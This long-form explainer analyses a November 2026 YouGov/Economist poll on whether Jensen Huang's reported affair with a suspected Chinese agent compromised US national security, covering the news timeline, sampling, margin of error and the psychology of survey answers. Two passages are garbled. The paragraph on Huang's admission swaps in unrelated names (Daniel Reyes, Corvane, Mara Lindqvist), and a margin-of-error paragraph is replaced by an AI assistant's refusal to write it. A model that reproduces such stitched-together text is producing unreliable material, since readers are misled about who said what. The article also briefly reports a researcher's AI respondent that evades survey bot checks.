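# The November 2026 poll on Jensen Huang's affair and US national security

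## What had been reported about Jensen Huang and Alice Huang when the poll was taken

From November 13 to 16, 2026, the polling company YouGov, working with *The Economist*, asked 1,628 US adult citizens whether Jensen Huang's extramarital affair had compromised US national security. Jensen Huang had run Nvidia, the American company whose chips power much of the world's artificial intelligence, until he resigned the day before the poll began. The first newspaper report on the relationship had appeared fifteen days before the poll began. US officials suspect the woman, a Chinese businesswoman named Alice Huang, of working for Chinese intelligence. Of those who answered, 54% said the affair had compromised national security and 17% said it had not.

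Jensen Huang and Alice Huang share a surname but are not related.

### The people, the companies and the chips

Jensen Huang, who is 63 and was born in Taiwan, co-founded Nvidia and led it for 33 years. The company designs graphics processing units, chips that do many simple calculations at once. Video games need this, and so does machine learning, because training an AI model mostly means repeating the same multiplications over billions of numbers. A laboratory needs tens of thousands of these chips to build a leading model, and Nvidia has long been the main supplier.

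A government can therefore withhold the chips from a rival. Export controls are US rules that forbid the sale of certain goods to certain countries and buyers, or allow it only under a license. The Commerce Department extended them to advanced AI chips in October 2022, citing Chinese military uses as a main reason, and its Bureau of Industry and Security enforces them. The broader aim is to deny China the technology it would need to match or overtake the United States in AI. The controls are vulnerable to resale. A company in Singapore can often lawfully buy chips that a company in Shanghai cannot. If it then quietly sends them on to China, which the trade calls diversion, the first sale appears lawful even though the controls have failed.

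The US has loosened its limits on which chips can be sold to China, after much lobbying by Jensen Huang. He pressed President Trump to allow sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to fit within the rules, and later of the H200, which is stronger though not Nvidia's best. Trump approved H200 sales in January 2026. According to *Nvidia chief seen as target of China spy plot* (2026), a ChinaTechNews.com summary of the New York Times' reporting, Jensen Huang and his wife went to Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida estate, to argue against a ban on chip sales to China that the administration was considering. He also negotiated a deal that gives the US government a 25% stake in certain chips that it lets Nvidia sell in China. Few H200s seem to have gone to China so far. Wu (2026), in *China dismisses as a smear campaign claims of a spy plot*, cites an August filing in which Nvidia reported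 only small sales, because the Chinese government was restricting them.

The worry about Jensen Huang's private life always extended beyond chip designs to his insight, however partial, into the president's thinking on chip sales, which the Chinese government would very much like to know.

Megaspeed International runs data centers from Singapore. Such companies buy servers full of chips and rent out the computing power. *Who is Alice Huang?* (Cole, 2026) traces Megaspeed to 7Road International, which its owners registered in Singapore in September 2015 and renamed in March 2023. The Associated Press (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns*, found in Singapore's corporate records that Megaspeed's total assets rose roughly 90-fold from late 2023 to 2024, to almost $3 billion, and that its revenue went from nothing to more than $294 million.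 Its website advertises a partnership with Nvidia. Megaspeed had already faced claims in 2025 that it was illicitly shipping Nvidia chips into China, which it denied.

Alice Huang, also known as Huang Le, is a Chinese citizen and a former top executive at Megaspeed. Little reliable information about her background is available. *Alice Huang, who reportedly had an affair with Nvidia CEO* (2026), an Associated Press profile published by ABC News, described her as a banker turned technology executive. Cole cites reports that she had worked at the bank HSBC and as a reporter for two Chinese broadcasters, CCTV and Hunan TV, but adds that *Newsweek* could not confirm them. Ruibao, a Chinese outlet, found a Huang Le on an old membership list of China's fund-management association, but found nothing on the list to show that this was the same person.

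### From the first report to the resignation

The story broke on Thursday, October 29, 2026, when the New York Times reported that American officials had concluded that Alice Huang was a Chinese intelligence asset, and that surveillance of her had revealed a "close relationship" with Jensen Huang. Slashdot's *Nvidia Chief Seen As Target of Chinese Spy Plot* (2026) reproduces a long extract from the report. The reporters relied on people briefed on the surveillance, who would not give their names because the findings came from classified intelligence, and on other officials, industry executives and analysts. According to the extract, officials had briefed Trump on the findings roughly a year earlier, and he had chosen not to act on them.

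Nvidia first responded that nothing unusual had happened. The company said that meeting customers is part of a chief executive's job and that Jensen Huang talks to thousands of customer executives every year. It said customers such as Megaspeed receive ordinary business information and "zero information relevant to national security". Nvidia was also confident that the US government would let it know if it believed that any person was a threat to American industry, although the report it was answering said the government had held such a suspicion for about a year. Megaspeed told the Times that it had hired outside lawyers to investigate and had notified the US government that it would cooperate.

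The next day, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the report "groundless speculation" and an attempt to smear China, according to AFP's *China Rejects Claims of Spying on Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). He repeated the denial in much the same terms on November 9. The state-owned *Global Times* also suggested a motive, saying that somebody always fires "from the shadows" when relations between the two countries improve.

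On November 6, in a second report excerpted in Slashdot's *China's Top Spy Agency Recruited Woman Who Targeted Jensen Huang* (2026), the Times reported that Alice Huang was a spy for the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. By the following day, US officials had described the "close relationship" as romantic, according to Moon's *China's main intelligence agency reportedly recruited the spy who targeted NVIDIA's CEO* (2026).

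Daniel Reyes confirmed an affair on Sunday, November 8, in an email to employees that his company, Corvane, published as *A Message to Our Company*. He wrote that he had been unfaithful to his wife and that there was no excuse for it, but he did not name the woman. In a separate paragraph, he addressed what he called the national security concerns in news reports, promising to cooperate with an investigation and conceding nothing. The claims that the woman was Mara Lindqvist and that she was working for a foreign government came from the *Halden Courier* and its sources.

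The investigation he mentioned was one that Nvidia's directors announced the same day, under a committee of independent directors with outside lawyers. The directors also wrote that they had "no reason to believe that either national security or NVIDIA secrets were compromised". That was the closest anyone at Nvidia came to answering the pollsters' question before the fieldwork, but the directors wrote it on the day they opened the inquiry, so it cannot have been a finding. In the same statement they declared their confidence in Jensen Huang, and four days later he was gone. On November 10 the independent directors hired Joon H. Kim, a former acting US Attorney in New York, and his firm Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz to run the investigation.

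Trump made his remarks about the FBI on Monday, November 9, though some accounts put them a day earlier. The Associated Press, in its coverage of the resignation, wrote that he had announced an FBI investigation "on Sunday". But *Donald Trump Backs Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Amid FBI Probe* (2026), which ChinaTechNews.com posted that Monday evening, Washington time, quotes him at a White House briefing and dates the briefing to Monday. Wu's story, which the Associated Press sent out shortly after six on Monday morning, covers Sunday's admission and the board's inquiry in some detail but doesn't mention the FBI. It would have been strange to leave out a presidential announcement made on Sunday. The Sunday date is probably a confusion with the board's announcement.

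Trump's remarks were less clear than the headlines suggested. "I know the FBI is looking into it in terms of something else," he told reporters, and he predicted that Jensen Huang would "be in good shape". The ChinaTechNews.com article took this to mean a counterintelligence investigation of the affair, but the words "something else" leave the subject of the FBI's interest open. Trump had also spoken with Jensen Huang that day and relayed his defense that he had no idea the woman was a spy. If that is true, and if the Times was right about the earlier briefing, Trump had known of the suspicion for a year while Jensen Huang had not. Reporters asked Trump whether he would raise the matter with the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, at a summit in Shenzhen the following week. He said that he didn't think so, and then that he might.

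Nvidia's shares had already fallen about 5% in premarket trading on November 9 and about 10% in premarket trading on November 12.

On that second date, a Thursday, Jensen Huang resigned as president, chief executive and director, with immediate effect. Nvidia made Colette Kress, its chief financial officer since 2013, interim chief executive while it looked for a permanent one. It also appointed Harvey Jones, a former head of the chip-design software company Synopsys, as its board's first chairman. In the announcement, Nvidia thanked Jensen Huang at length but gave no reason for his departure. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns, CFO Colette Kress Named Interim Leader*, noted that the announcement also contained no statement from him. The board did not announce any finding that something had leaked, and espionage was not its only concern, because the Times had reported the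 day before that he had also had an affair with an Nvidia employee who reported to him. Even so, a person who heard the news that evening could well have taken the resignation as proof of a leak.

Earlier the same day, Megaspeed's chairman and chief executive, Tan Yong Pong, had promised to work with the US government and said that a US law firm would carry out a "comprehensive census" of the company's chips. The Associated Press called this Megaspeed's first statement since the scandal broke, but the company had already given one to the Times two weeks earlier.

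### What a respondent could have known

The poll's first respondents answered on November 13. Those who had followed the news closely knew that Jensen Huang had admitted an affair and lost his job, that unnamed US officials believed Alice Huang was a Chinese agent, that the Chinese government denied it, and that Nvidia's directors saw no sign of damage. They might also have known that Congress was now involved. *Nvidia keeps its Jensen Huang probe open as Congress calls him in* (Stanciuc, 2026) gathered reports that day that three Republican committee chairs wanted to interview him behind closed doors on December 1 and were prepared to subpoena him, and that he had since agreed to testify. The Senate Banking Committee wanted him on December 3. Stanciuc also cited a single-source report that Nvidia would continue its investigation even though he had left.

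On November 15, while people were still answering the poll, Megaspeed said that Alice Huang had left the company in 2025, according to PBS News' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025 as company conducts internal probe* (2026). Until then, press reports had disagreed about whether she still worked there. On November 9, Cole described her as an executive of the company, while Wu described her as a former executive.

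Nobody outside the government could have seen the intelligence. The FBI, Joon Kim, Megaspeed's lawyers and Congress had announced no results. George Chen, a partner at the consultancy The Asia Group, had told reporters on November 9 that the key questions were whether Jensen Huang knew of any espionage and whether any confidential or strategically sensitive information had got out, and that both needed evidence. A week later, the public still had only statements from interested parties on either question, namely Jensen Huang's denial, which Trump had relayed, and the directors' statement of November 8.

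Most Americans do not follow a corporate scandal this closely, and those who saw only the headlines would have formed a firmer impression than the reporting supported. *Newsweek* kept the word "alleged" in its headline, but Engadget, which published Moon's article, wrote of "the spy who targeted NVIDIA's CEO" and used "reportedly" only about who had recruited her. Trump also used the word "spy" without qualification when he repeated what Jensen Huang had told him.

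Some of what people now associate with the affair emerged after the poll, so it could not have influenced the answers. On November 22, six days after the fieldwork ended, The New York Times' *US tracked Alice Huang's contacts with China spy agency during Nvidia affair* (2026) dated the alleged contacts with the Ministry of State Security to between spring 2025 and fall 2026. The dates that Congress had proposed for Jensen Huang's testimony were all in December.

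## What the poll asked, who answered and how exact the 54% is

Both published figures come from the headline of YouGov's *54% of Americans think Jensen Huang’s affair with Alice Huang has compromised* (2026), an article on that week's survey. The headline paraphrases the question. The question's exact wording, the answer options, the results by party and age, and the margin of error were unavailable.

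The missing wording matters because YouGov may have asked only whether the affair had compromised national security, or it may have first explained that US officials suspect Alice Huang of working for Chinese intelligence. Someone who had never heard of her could answer from that explanation alone. The answer options matter too, because pollsters sometimes offer graded answers, such as "definitely" and "probably", and add the top two together for a headline. If most of the 54% said "probably", the result would be weaker than if they had all given a plain yes.

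The 54% and the 17% leave 29% of respondents, though rounding could make it 28% or 30%. The headline doesn't include their answers. They may have been undecided, since Economist/YouGov polls often offer "not sure" as an answer. If they were all unsure, the share is high for this series. On whether the country is headed in the right direction, 8% or 9% were unsure in each of four polls between November 2025 and May 2026. Among those who took a side on the affair, about three in four (54 out of 71) said that it had compromised national security.

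The poll received little press coverage. The Italian broadcaster Sky TG24 introduced it in *Cosa pensano gli americani del caso Huang?* (2026) by saying that concern about the affair was very widespread. This differs slightly from YouGov's claim, because a person can worry that the affair has done damage without believing that it has. Such a person might well be among the 29%.

The affair was a small part of a long questionnaire. The list of tables from The Economist/YouGov (2026) starts with the direction of the country and its most important problem, followed by favorability ratings for thirteen public figures, including Jensen Huang. His rating was also unavailable. The next thirty or so items are about President Trump, including whether he is corrupt, whether he is honest and whether he uses his office for personal gain. The affair is not among the first 22 groups of questions, so if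 the tables follow the order of the questionnaire, respondents were asked about it only after all of these.

Earlier questions can affect later answers. After several minutes of questions about corruption in Washington, some respondents may be more inclined to think badly of an executive who lobbied the president, while Trump supporters who have just defended the president thirty times may be less inclined to. These effects could cancel out, or one could be larger. The headline figures don't show the net effect, but YouGov could measure it by giving half the sample the questions in a different order.

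YouGov did publish a split by party for the same poll's question about data centers: 61% of Democrats and 33% of Republicans said that building new ones was bad for the country. Those figures don't show how the parties split on the affair. Democrats might be harsher on Jensen Huang because he was close to Trump, but Republicans might be harsher because of China.

### How YouGov finds its respondents

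YouGov uses an opt-in panel, a large pool of people who have signed up to answer surveys online, and tries to select volunteers who together resemble the country. In a textbook poll, the pollster instead picks names at random from the whole population, so everyone has a known chance of selection.

*Immigration, Trump approval, Epstein, the 2026 election, AI, climate change* (Rossell Hayes, Montgomery and Orth, 2026) describes how this worked for a February 2026 poll. *Trump approval slump persists, economic worries grow, Trump's Ukraine plan* (Montgomery and Bialik, 2025) gives the same account of a poll from late 2025. YouGov very probably did the same in November 2026.

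YouGov first draws a random sample of records from the 2019 American Community Survey, a very large survey by the US Census Bureau. It stratifies the draw by gender, age, race, education, region and voter registration, taking a set share from each group so that chance cannot leave it with, say, too few older women in the South. YouGov then selects panel members so that the poll's sample as a whole resembles these records.

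YouGov may have interviewed somewhat more people than the 1,628 in the mid-November poll's final sample. *National Survey of American Adults* (Cluverius and Castro Cornejo, 2026) reports that, for a different survey, YouGov interviewed 1,092 people and matched them down to a final sample of 1,000.

The pattern describes the country in 2019, and the volunteers never fit it perfectly, so YouGov finishes by weighting the sample. It counts some respondents more than others until the sample matches the population on gender, age, race, education, region and other traits, such as past vote.

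Invented numbers can show how weighting works. If people without a college degree make up 60% of adult citizens but only 50% of a sample, the pollster counts each of them as 1.2 people and each graduate as 0.8. If 60% of the non-graduates and 45% of the graduates think the affair compromised national security, a raw count gives 52.5%. The weighted figure is 0.6 × 60% plus 0.4 × 45%, or 54%.

Weighting can move a result by a point or two. Here it would make the result more accurate, as long as the non-graduates on the panel think like non-graduates in general. Otherwise, the pollster is giving more weight to people who don't represent that group.

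The target population was adult citizens, so "Americans" in the headline leaves out noncitizen residents, including many immigrants from China and many engineers in the chip industry.

### The margin of error

Even a perfectly drawn sample differs a little from the population by chance. The usual formula for the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share giving an answer and n is the number of people in the sample. If a pollster drew many such samples, about 19 in 20 would land within that distance of the true share. With p = 0.54 and n = 1,628, the margin is 2.4 percentage points.

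That is too small for this poll, because weighting has a cost. When some people count for more than others, the result depends more heavily on fewer people, and their individual quirks matter more. Statisticians express the loss as an effective sample size, the number of equally weighted people who would give the same precision:

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

In the invented example above, the weights of 1.2 and 0.8 would reduce the effective sample size only slightly, from 1,628 to 1,565. But YouGov weights on many traits, and some respondents (perhaps young men without a degree who didn't vote) may have to represent many others.

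Earlier polls in the series suggest how much precision is lost in total. The closest match is the Economist/YouGov (2025) survey of November 28 to December 1, 2025, which also had 1,628 respondents and a published margin of ±3.2 points. The other polls compared here are from November 7–10 and 15–17, 2025, and February 13–16 and May 15–18, 2026. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published margins.

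| Dates of the poll | People | Margin from chance alone | Published margin | Published ÷ chance alone | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 7–10, 2025 | 1,663 | ±2.4 | ±3.5 | 1.46 | about 780 |
| November 15–17, 2025 | 1,549 | ±2.5 | ±3.5 | 1.41 | about 780 |
| November 28–December 1, 2025 | 1,628 | ±2.4 | ±3.2 | 1.32 | about 940 |
| February 13–16, 2026 | 1,682 | ±2.4 | ±3.1 | 1.30 | about 1,000 |
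| May 15–18, 2026 | 1,549 | ±2.5 | ±3.3 | 1.33 | about 880 |

The published margins are 30% to 46% wider than the simple formula gives. Cluverius and Castro Cornejo published ±4.05 points for their 1,000 people, also about 1.3 times the simple figure, and say this includes the effects of weighting and survey design. Polls of the same size can have different margins, as the two with 1,549 people do, because a sample that happens to resemble the country needs less weighting.

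For the mid-November poll, this range of ratios implies a margin of error between ±3.2 and ±3.5 points. The lower figure is more likely because it fits the three most recent polls in the table.

With a margin of error of ±3.2 points, between about 51% and 57% of adult citizens would say that the affair compromised national security. With ±3.5 points, the lower end is 50.5%. YouGov rounds to whole numbers, so its 54% could be as low as 53.5%, which would put the lower end at 50% with the wider margin. A majority probably held this view, but a narrow one. If exactly half of adult citizens held it, a poll like this one would still find 54% or more once or twice in a hundred tries.

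The lead over the opposite answer is far safer. A gap between two answers in the same poll has its own margin, because each person who switches from one to the other changes the gap by two people's worth:

1.96 × √((p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²) / n)

I can't write this paragraph as fact because I don't know of an affair involving Jensen Huang or a November 2026 poll about one. If you share the published poll and reliable reporting on the affair, I can write the paragraph from those, including the margin of error.

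Results for smaller groups are much less precise. If Democrats and Republicans each made up about a third of the sample, the margin of error would be around ±5.5 points for either party and around ±8 for the difference between them. The 28-point difference on data centers is well outside that margin, but a 6-point difference between the parties on the affair could easily be chance. A change of less than about 4.5 points between two polls of this size and type could also easily be chance.

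### Errors that the margin does not cover

This arithmetic treats the weighted respondents as a random sample of the country. But they are volunteers, who may differ from other people in ways the weighting doesn't correct. For example, they may follow the news more closely, and it isn't obvious how that would affect the result. People who followed the story closely would have known that nobody had publicly shown that anything leaked, but they would also have seen the word "spy" more often.

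If the 54% is 4 points too high, there is no majority. For the two answers to be tied, the poll would have to have counted 18 or 19 people in every hundred under the wrong answer.

Elections offer one check on errors of this kind, because polls can be compared with the actual vote. In its last national polling for *The Economist* before the 2024 presidential election, YouGov had Kamala Harris narrowly ahead, but Donald Trump won the popular vote by about a point and a half. YouGov missed the margin by a few points, which was enough to put the wrong candidate ahead in a close race but is much smaller than a gap of 37 points. The comparison is imperfect because voters have usually thought about their choice, while many respondents may never have considered Jensen Huang's effect on national security before YouGov asked.

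Some respondents click through a survey without reading it, often for the small rewards that panels pay. If they choose at random, they make the shares for each answer more equal, and the true figure would be somewhat higher than 54%. If they tend to agree with whatever they see, they inflate the 54%. *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (Mercer, Kennedy and Keeter, 2024), a Pew Research Center analysis, describes a case of this inflation. In a December 2023 Economist/YouGov poll, 20% of adults under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew put the same statement to a panel that it recruits by mail from randomly chosen addresses, only 3% of that age group agreed.

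That error is alarming, but careless agreement distorts a large share much less than one close to zero, where nearly everyone who agrees does so by mistake. Leaving weights aside, 54% of 1,628 is about 879 people. For the true share to be only 50% after removing careless answers, around 130 of those 879 would have to have picked "compromised" without meaning it. That is 8% of the whole sample, all erring in the same direction. It is not impossible, particularly if the question was a simple yes or no with "yes" listed first. For the two answers to be level, about 600 people would have to have picked "compromised" without meaning it.

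The same arithmetic applies to answers written by AI, which are harder to catch. Pollsters have long used trick questions and simple puzzles to screen out bots and inattentive people. Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built an AI respondent that maintains a consistent made-up identity, and reported in *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (2025) that it passed nearly all such checks. He also calculated that between 10 and 52 fake responses would have been enough to change who was leading in seven national polls before the 2024 election, where the races were very close. Changing the leading answer on Jensen Huang would have taken hundreds of fakes, and anyone attempting it would have needed a great many YouGov accounts in advance, because YouGov selects respondents from its own panel. Fake answers are more likely to come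 from someone running bots to collect survey rewards, who has no particular reason to care how the bots answer questions about Nvidia.

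## What a survey answer shows when the fact is not public

Most opinion poll questions ask about something respondents know better than anyone else, such as whether they approve of the president. The question about Jensen Huang was different. It asked whether an alleged affair had compromised national security. On any one meaning of "compromised", that question has a factual answer, but respondents had no means of checking it. Their answers are evidence of what Americans think. Whether they are also evidence of what happened depends on how respondents arrived at them.

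### Knowledge, belief, suspicion and disapproval

A person would know that the alleged affair compromised security only if they were right about it and had good grounds, such as having read the intelligence. Few Americans could be in that position, and YouGov is very unlikely to have interviewed one of them.

Belief requires much less. A respondent might reason that the unnamed officials are probably right about Alice Huang, that a Chinese agent would not spend months on the head of Nvidia for nothing, and that she must therefore have learned something. Each step of that inference could be wrong, but the person who makes it does believe that damage occurred.

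Someone who merely suspects damage thinks it likely or doesn't want to rule it out. If the only choices are "yes", "no" and "not sure", this person might say "yes" on Friday and "not sure" on Monday without learning anything in between.

A respondent may answer "yes, it compromised national security" without having any view about a leak. They may think it disgracefully reckless for a man in Jensen Huang's position to have an affair with a woman whom US officials suspect of spying. Because the pollster hasn't asked about recklessness, "yes" is the closest available answer.

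All these respondents count equally toward the 54%, but they would react differently to new evidence. If investigators established that nothing had leaked and that nobody had gained leverage over Jensen Huang, respondents who had believed otherwise would have to admit a mistake. Those who were expressing disapproval could keep their opinion, because they had never meant that anything leaked.

The 17% who said "no" could not check either, and their claim is harder to support because a single leak would make it false. A careful respondent who had noticed that nobody had publicly shown any damage would probably choose "not sure" if YouGov offered it. The 17% is therefore a poor measure of how many people were unconvinced, which could be as much as 46% of the sample.

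### People who answer without an opinion

Some respondents may have had no view until they saw the question. In *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (1964), the American political scientist Philip Converse showed how common this can be. He used a study that asked the same people the same policy questions about every two years. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had answered at random.

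Converse found that people's answers in the first interview predicted their answers in the third just as well as their answers in the second did. If people had been changing their minds gradually, the more recent answers would have predicted better. He proposed that the public consisted of a group with fixed opinions and a group answering at random.

Converse tested this most closely on a question about whether the government should leave housing and electric power to private business. Under his model, anyone who switched sides between the first two interviews had to be guessing, so their second answer should have no relation to their third. Those who hadn't switched would be a mixture of people with real opinions and guessers who happened to repeat their answer, and the model predicted a correlation of 0.47 between this group's second and third answers. He found correlations of 0.004 for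 the switchers and 0.49 for the others.

A rough calculation shows what the model would imply for a typical question. If a share *s* of people have fixed opinions and the rest flip coins, the share who take the same side twice is

s + (1 − s) / 2

Setting this equal to 13/20 gives *s* = 0.3, so three people in ten would have a real opinion. This estimate is probably too low, because the other questions fitted the model less well and Converse accepted that a few people had genuinely changed their minds. He also found much steadier answers among people who had shown unprompted interest in a subject.

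People will even give opinions about things that don't exist. In a study published in 1980, George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked people whether the Public Affairs Act of 1975 should be repealed. The researchers had invented the act, but a third of respondents took a firm position, according to *Vanity Fair* (2019), a University of Cincinnati news item about a magazine story that retold the experiment. When the researchers first gave people an explicit chance to say they had no opinion, the share who took a position fell to about one in ten.

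These invented opinions may not be random. At about the same time, the survey researchers Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked people about an Agricultural Trade Act that hardly anyone could have heard of. About two-thirds of those who gave an opinion favored it. Schuman and Presser argued that people had made an educated guess about what such a law would do and answered sensibly on that basis.

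Andersen, Mayerl and colleagues (2023), in *Pseudo-Opinions in Online Surveys*, doubted that this holds without an interviewer. They asked 1,288 members of an online panel in Germany whether their opinion of 14 organizations was mostly positive or mostly negative. Eight were real and six were invented, including a "Coastal Aid Agency" and a "World Space Agency". The researchers timed every answer and found that quick, automatic responses were more likely to be opinions on invented organizations. They argue that an uneven split doesn't prove that people have thought about the question, because careless respondents have habits, such as agreeing with whatever they read. When the researchers added a visible "don't know" option, far fewer people gave an opinion on the invented organizations.

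People who follow the news may still give opinions on things they know nothing about. *Fictitious issues revisited* (Sturgis and Smith, 2010) found that Britons who said they were interested in politics were more likely to evaluate policies that did not exist. Earlier American studies had found this behavior mostly among less educated people.

The affair, unlike the Public Affairs Act, was real and prominent in the news. Even so, many respondents had probably known of Jensen Huang for only a short time. In April 2026, six months before the first report of the affair, 45% of the 2,000 adults in Verasight's *Many Americans don't know who Jensen Huang is* (2026) said they were not familiar with him, and another 25% were neither favorable nor unfavorable. In November, 71% of YouGov's respondents took a side on how his affair had affected the country. If both surveys are about right, at least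 16% of Americans were unfamiliar with him in April but took a side in November. Many will have learned about him from the news coverage, though some may have first heard of him in the questionnaire.

### How far guessing could change the result

Leaving out the 29% who did not take a side raises YouGov's 54% to 76% (54 out of 71), which makes the result look more decisive. The higher figure would describe the whole country only if that 29% split the same way as everyone else.

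Suppose that 20% of the sample had no view but answered anyway, with 14% of the sample saying "yes" and 6% saying "no". Nobody has measured the real guessing rates, so these are made up to show how large the effect could be.

| | Whole sample | Invented guessers | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 54 | 14 | 40 |
| No | 17 | 6 | 11 |
| Took no side | 29 | 0 | 29 |
| Total | 100 | 20 | 80 |
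| "Yes" as a share of the total | 54% | 70% | 50% |
| "Yes" as a share of those who took a side | 76% | 70% | 78% |

Without the guessers, "yes" falls to 40 out of 80, or 50%, which is no longer a majority. "Yes" still leads "no". Of the 51 remaining people who took a side, 40 said "yes", or 78%, a slightly higher share than before.

The result depends on how the guessers split. If they had flipped coins, as in Converse's model, 10 points would have gone to each answer. "Yes" would then have 44 of the remaining 80 points, or 55%, and 86% of those who took a side. If all 20 points of guesses had gone to "yes", it would have about 43% of the remaining points and 67% of those who took a side. So "yes" stays well ahead of "no" even with a large amount of guessing, but a moderate amount that leans toward "yes" is enough to remove its majority.

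### Answers built from whatever comes to mind

Guesses on this question are likely to lean toward "yes". In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (1992), the political scientists John Zaller and Stanley Feldman argued that most people hold a mixture of "considerations", or reasons for favoring one side or the other, rather than a fixed opinion or none at all. People answer a question by averaging the considerations that come to mind, and those they have thought about recently are more likely to come to mind. Someone who rarely thinks about the subject may think of only one, which then decides the answer.

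In one of their examples, a teacher told an interviewer in May 1987 that the government should spend more because schools were in crisis. A month later, the same teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and did not mention schools. Both answers were sincere. When interviewers made people discuss an issue before answering, roughly three-quarters showed some sign of mixed feelings.

The questionnaire itself can supply the considerations behind an answer. Zaller and Feldman describe a Cold War experiment in which 37% of respondents were willing to let communist reporters work in the United States. Researchers first asked another group whether American reporters should be allowed into Russia, which most people favored. That question brought fairness to mind, and 73% of the group were then willing to admit the communist reporters.

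The question about Jensen Huang joined an affair, a suspected spy and national security, and each gives a person who knows little else about the case a reason to say "yes". Even if YouGov left the suspicion out of its wording, respondents could have learned of it from recent news. The one-sentence summary of ABC News' *How Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's extramarital affair could cause collateral damage* (2026), published two days before the fieldwork began, mentions an affair with "a Chinese businesswoman" who is "suspected of spying". The main reasons to say "no" were harder to recall: a sentence in a statement by Nvidia's directors, and the absence of any public evidence of a leak, which is the kind of fact headlines rarely report.

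A pollster could measure this by splitting the sample at random into three groups. The first would read only a claim that Jensen Huang had an affair with a businesswoman. The second would also read a claim that US officials suspect her of working for Chinese intelligence, and the third would read both claims and the directors' denial. If the share answering "yes" varied by 20 points between the groups, much of the 54% would be a reaction to what people had just read. If it barely changed, people had probably made up their minds beforehand.

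Respondents may well have made up their minds before they were polled, because Zaller and Feldman's theory is weakest on questions about people. Other researchers had argued that people update a running verdict as they learn new things, and later remember the verdict but not the reasons. Zaller and Feldman replied that nobody had found this happening with policies, but accepted that it happened with judgments of people. A respondent who decided on November 8 that Jensen Huang had let the country down could have reported that verdict a week later. The answer would then be more stable than their theory implies, but it would be a judgment of Huang more than of the leak.

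Their prediction that people who stopped to think would give more consistent answers from month to month also failed. On the whole they did not, and the less politically aware were less consistent. Asking respondents to think harder about Jensen Huang would not necessarily produce a better measurement.

### Party loyalty

People also use factual questions to support their side. A Democrat who says that unemployment rose under a Republican president may believe it, or may just want to criticize him. Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, tried to separate belief from partisan support by offering some respondents small payments for correct answers and for admitting that they didn't know. The payments sharply reduced the gap between Democrats and Republicans. Much of the gap had apparently come from people supporting their party rather than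 reporting what they believed, and people often recognized that they did not know the answer.

However, Dolan (2020), in *The partisan divide in factual beliefs is not just insincere political cheerleading*, reports on a study in the *American Journal of Political Science* that concluded partisans mostly believe what they say. Both findings can be true if the amount of pretense varies with the subject and how researchers test for it.

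Without party figures for this question, nobody can say how much party loyalty affected the 54%. The effect was probably limited, because the affair had no obvious party line and partisans who wanted to support their side would have had to work out which answer did so.

A pollster could not simply repeat the payment experiment either, because nobody could say which answers had earned the money. The pollster could promise to pay for correct answers if an official inquiry later settled the matter. A simpler method would be to ask how likely it is, from 0 to 100, that the affair compromised national security. The answers would distinguish people who merely suspected damage from people who were sure of it.

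### Whether a guess from the news is a reasonable judgment

A respondent could still reasonably answer "yes". People constantly judge facts they cannot check, and juries convict on inference. A respondent who knew that officials suspected Alice Huang of being a Chinese agent, and that Jensen Huang had lost his job, had some grounds for thinking that damage was more likely than not. Zaller and Feldman similarly defend unstable opinions, which may rest on "real considerations" even if other considerations would come to mind next month. They would read the 54% as the share of people whose reasons, on balance, favored "yes".

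That share is not the probability that security was compromised. The poll could show 100% answering "yes" if every American thought the chance was 60%, and 0% if they all thought it was 40%.

The Marquis de Condorcet, an 18th-century French mathematician, showed that a majority can nonetheless be a better judge than its members. If each voter is even slightly more likely to be right than wrong, and all judge independently, the majority of a large group is almost certain to be right. About 1,156 people took a side in this poll. If each independently had a 55% chance of being right, the majority would be right more than 99.9% of the time.

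The poll's respondents did not judge independently. Nearly everything they could have known about Alice Huang's alleged intelligence work came from the same unnamed officials, through a few newspaper reports, so their answers add very little evidence to those reports. Whether most of those who took a side were right depends on whether the officials were right about her and she did obtain something.

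## What it means for national security to be compromised

Two people could agree on every fact about Jensen Huang and Alice Huang and still give YouGov opposite answers, because "compromised" has several meanings.

In the narrowest sense, national security is compromised when someone exposes classified information, which the government has formally marked as secret. A broader sense includes exposing sensitive information that isn't classified. At a chip company, this might be an unreleased design, technical data that export controls keep from China, a plan for allocating scarce chips, or a list of the people the chief executive talks to.

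"Compromised" can also describe a person. A man with a secret he badly wants to keep is open to pressure, even if nobody has threatened him yet. A foreign government might use someone the president trusts to influence policy, without the president knowing that the government is behind the advice. Many people also call security compromised when someone has created an opening that a foreign government could have used, whether or not it did.

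### How officials define a compromise

Government manuals define *compromise* in different ways. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, lists nine definitions. The narrowest comes from the National Security Agency and covers only the disclosure of classified data to people not authorized to receive it. Most of the others come from computer security and cover sensitive data in general, such as the secret keys that decrypt messages.

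The definitions also differ on how certain a disclosure must be. One defines a compromise as a judgment that a disclosure has occurred, based on "the preponderance of the evidence", which is the "more likely than not" standard of an American civil suit. Another requires only that a disclosure "may have occurred". The US military's definition, which ATIS's *compromise* reproduces in a telecommunications glossary, covers the "known or suspected exposure" of classified information or clandestine assets to an unauthorized person.

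This low bar makes sense for people who protect codes. If a clerk leaves a codebook on a train, the army should change the code that night, whether or not an enemy has found the book, because changing it takes little effort and waiting for proof could be disastrous. But this is a rule about when to take precautions, so an officer who declares the code compromised is not claiming that the enemy has read anything, although most newspaper readers would probably take the word that way.

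A respondent who suspected that Jensen Huang had revealed something classified could therefore answer "yes" in the military sense of the word. Suspecting that Alice Huang was a spy would not be enough, because the definition also requires a suspicion that something was exposed.

### Foreign contacts, affairs and secrets under the clearance rules

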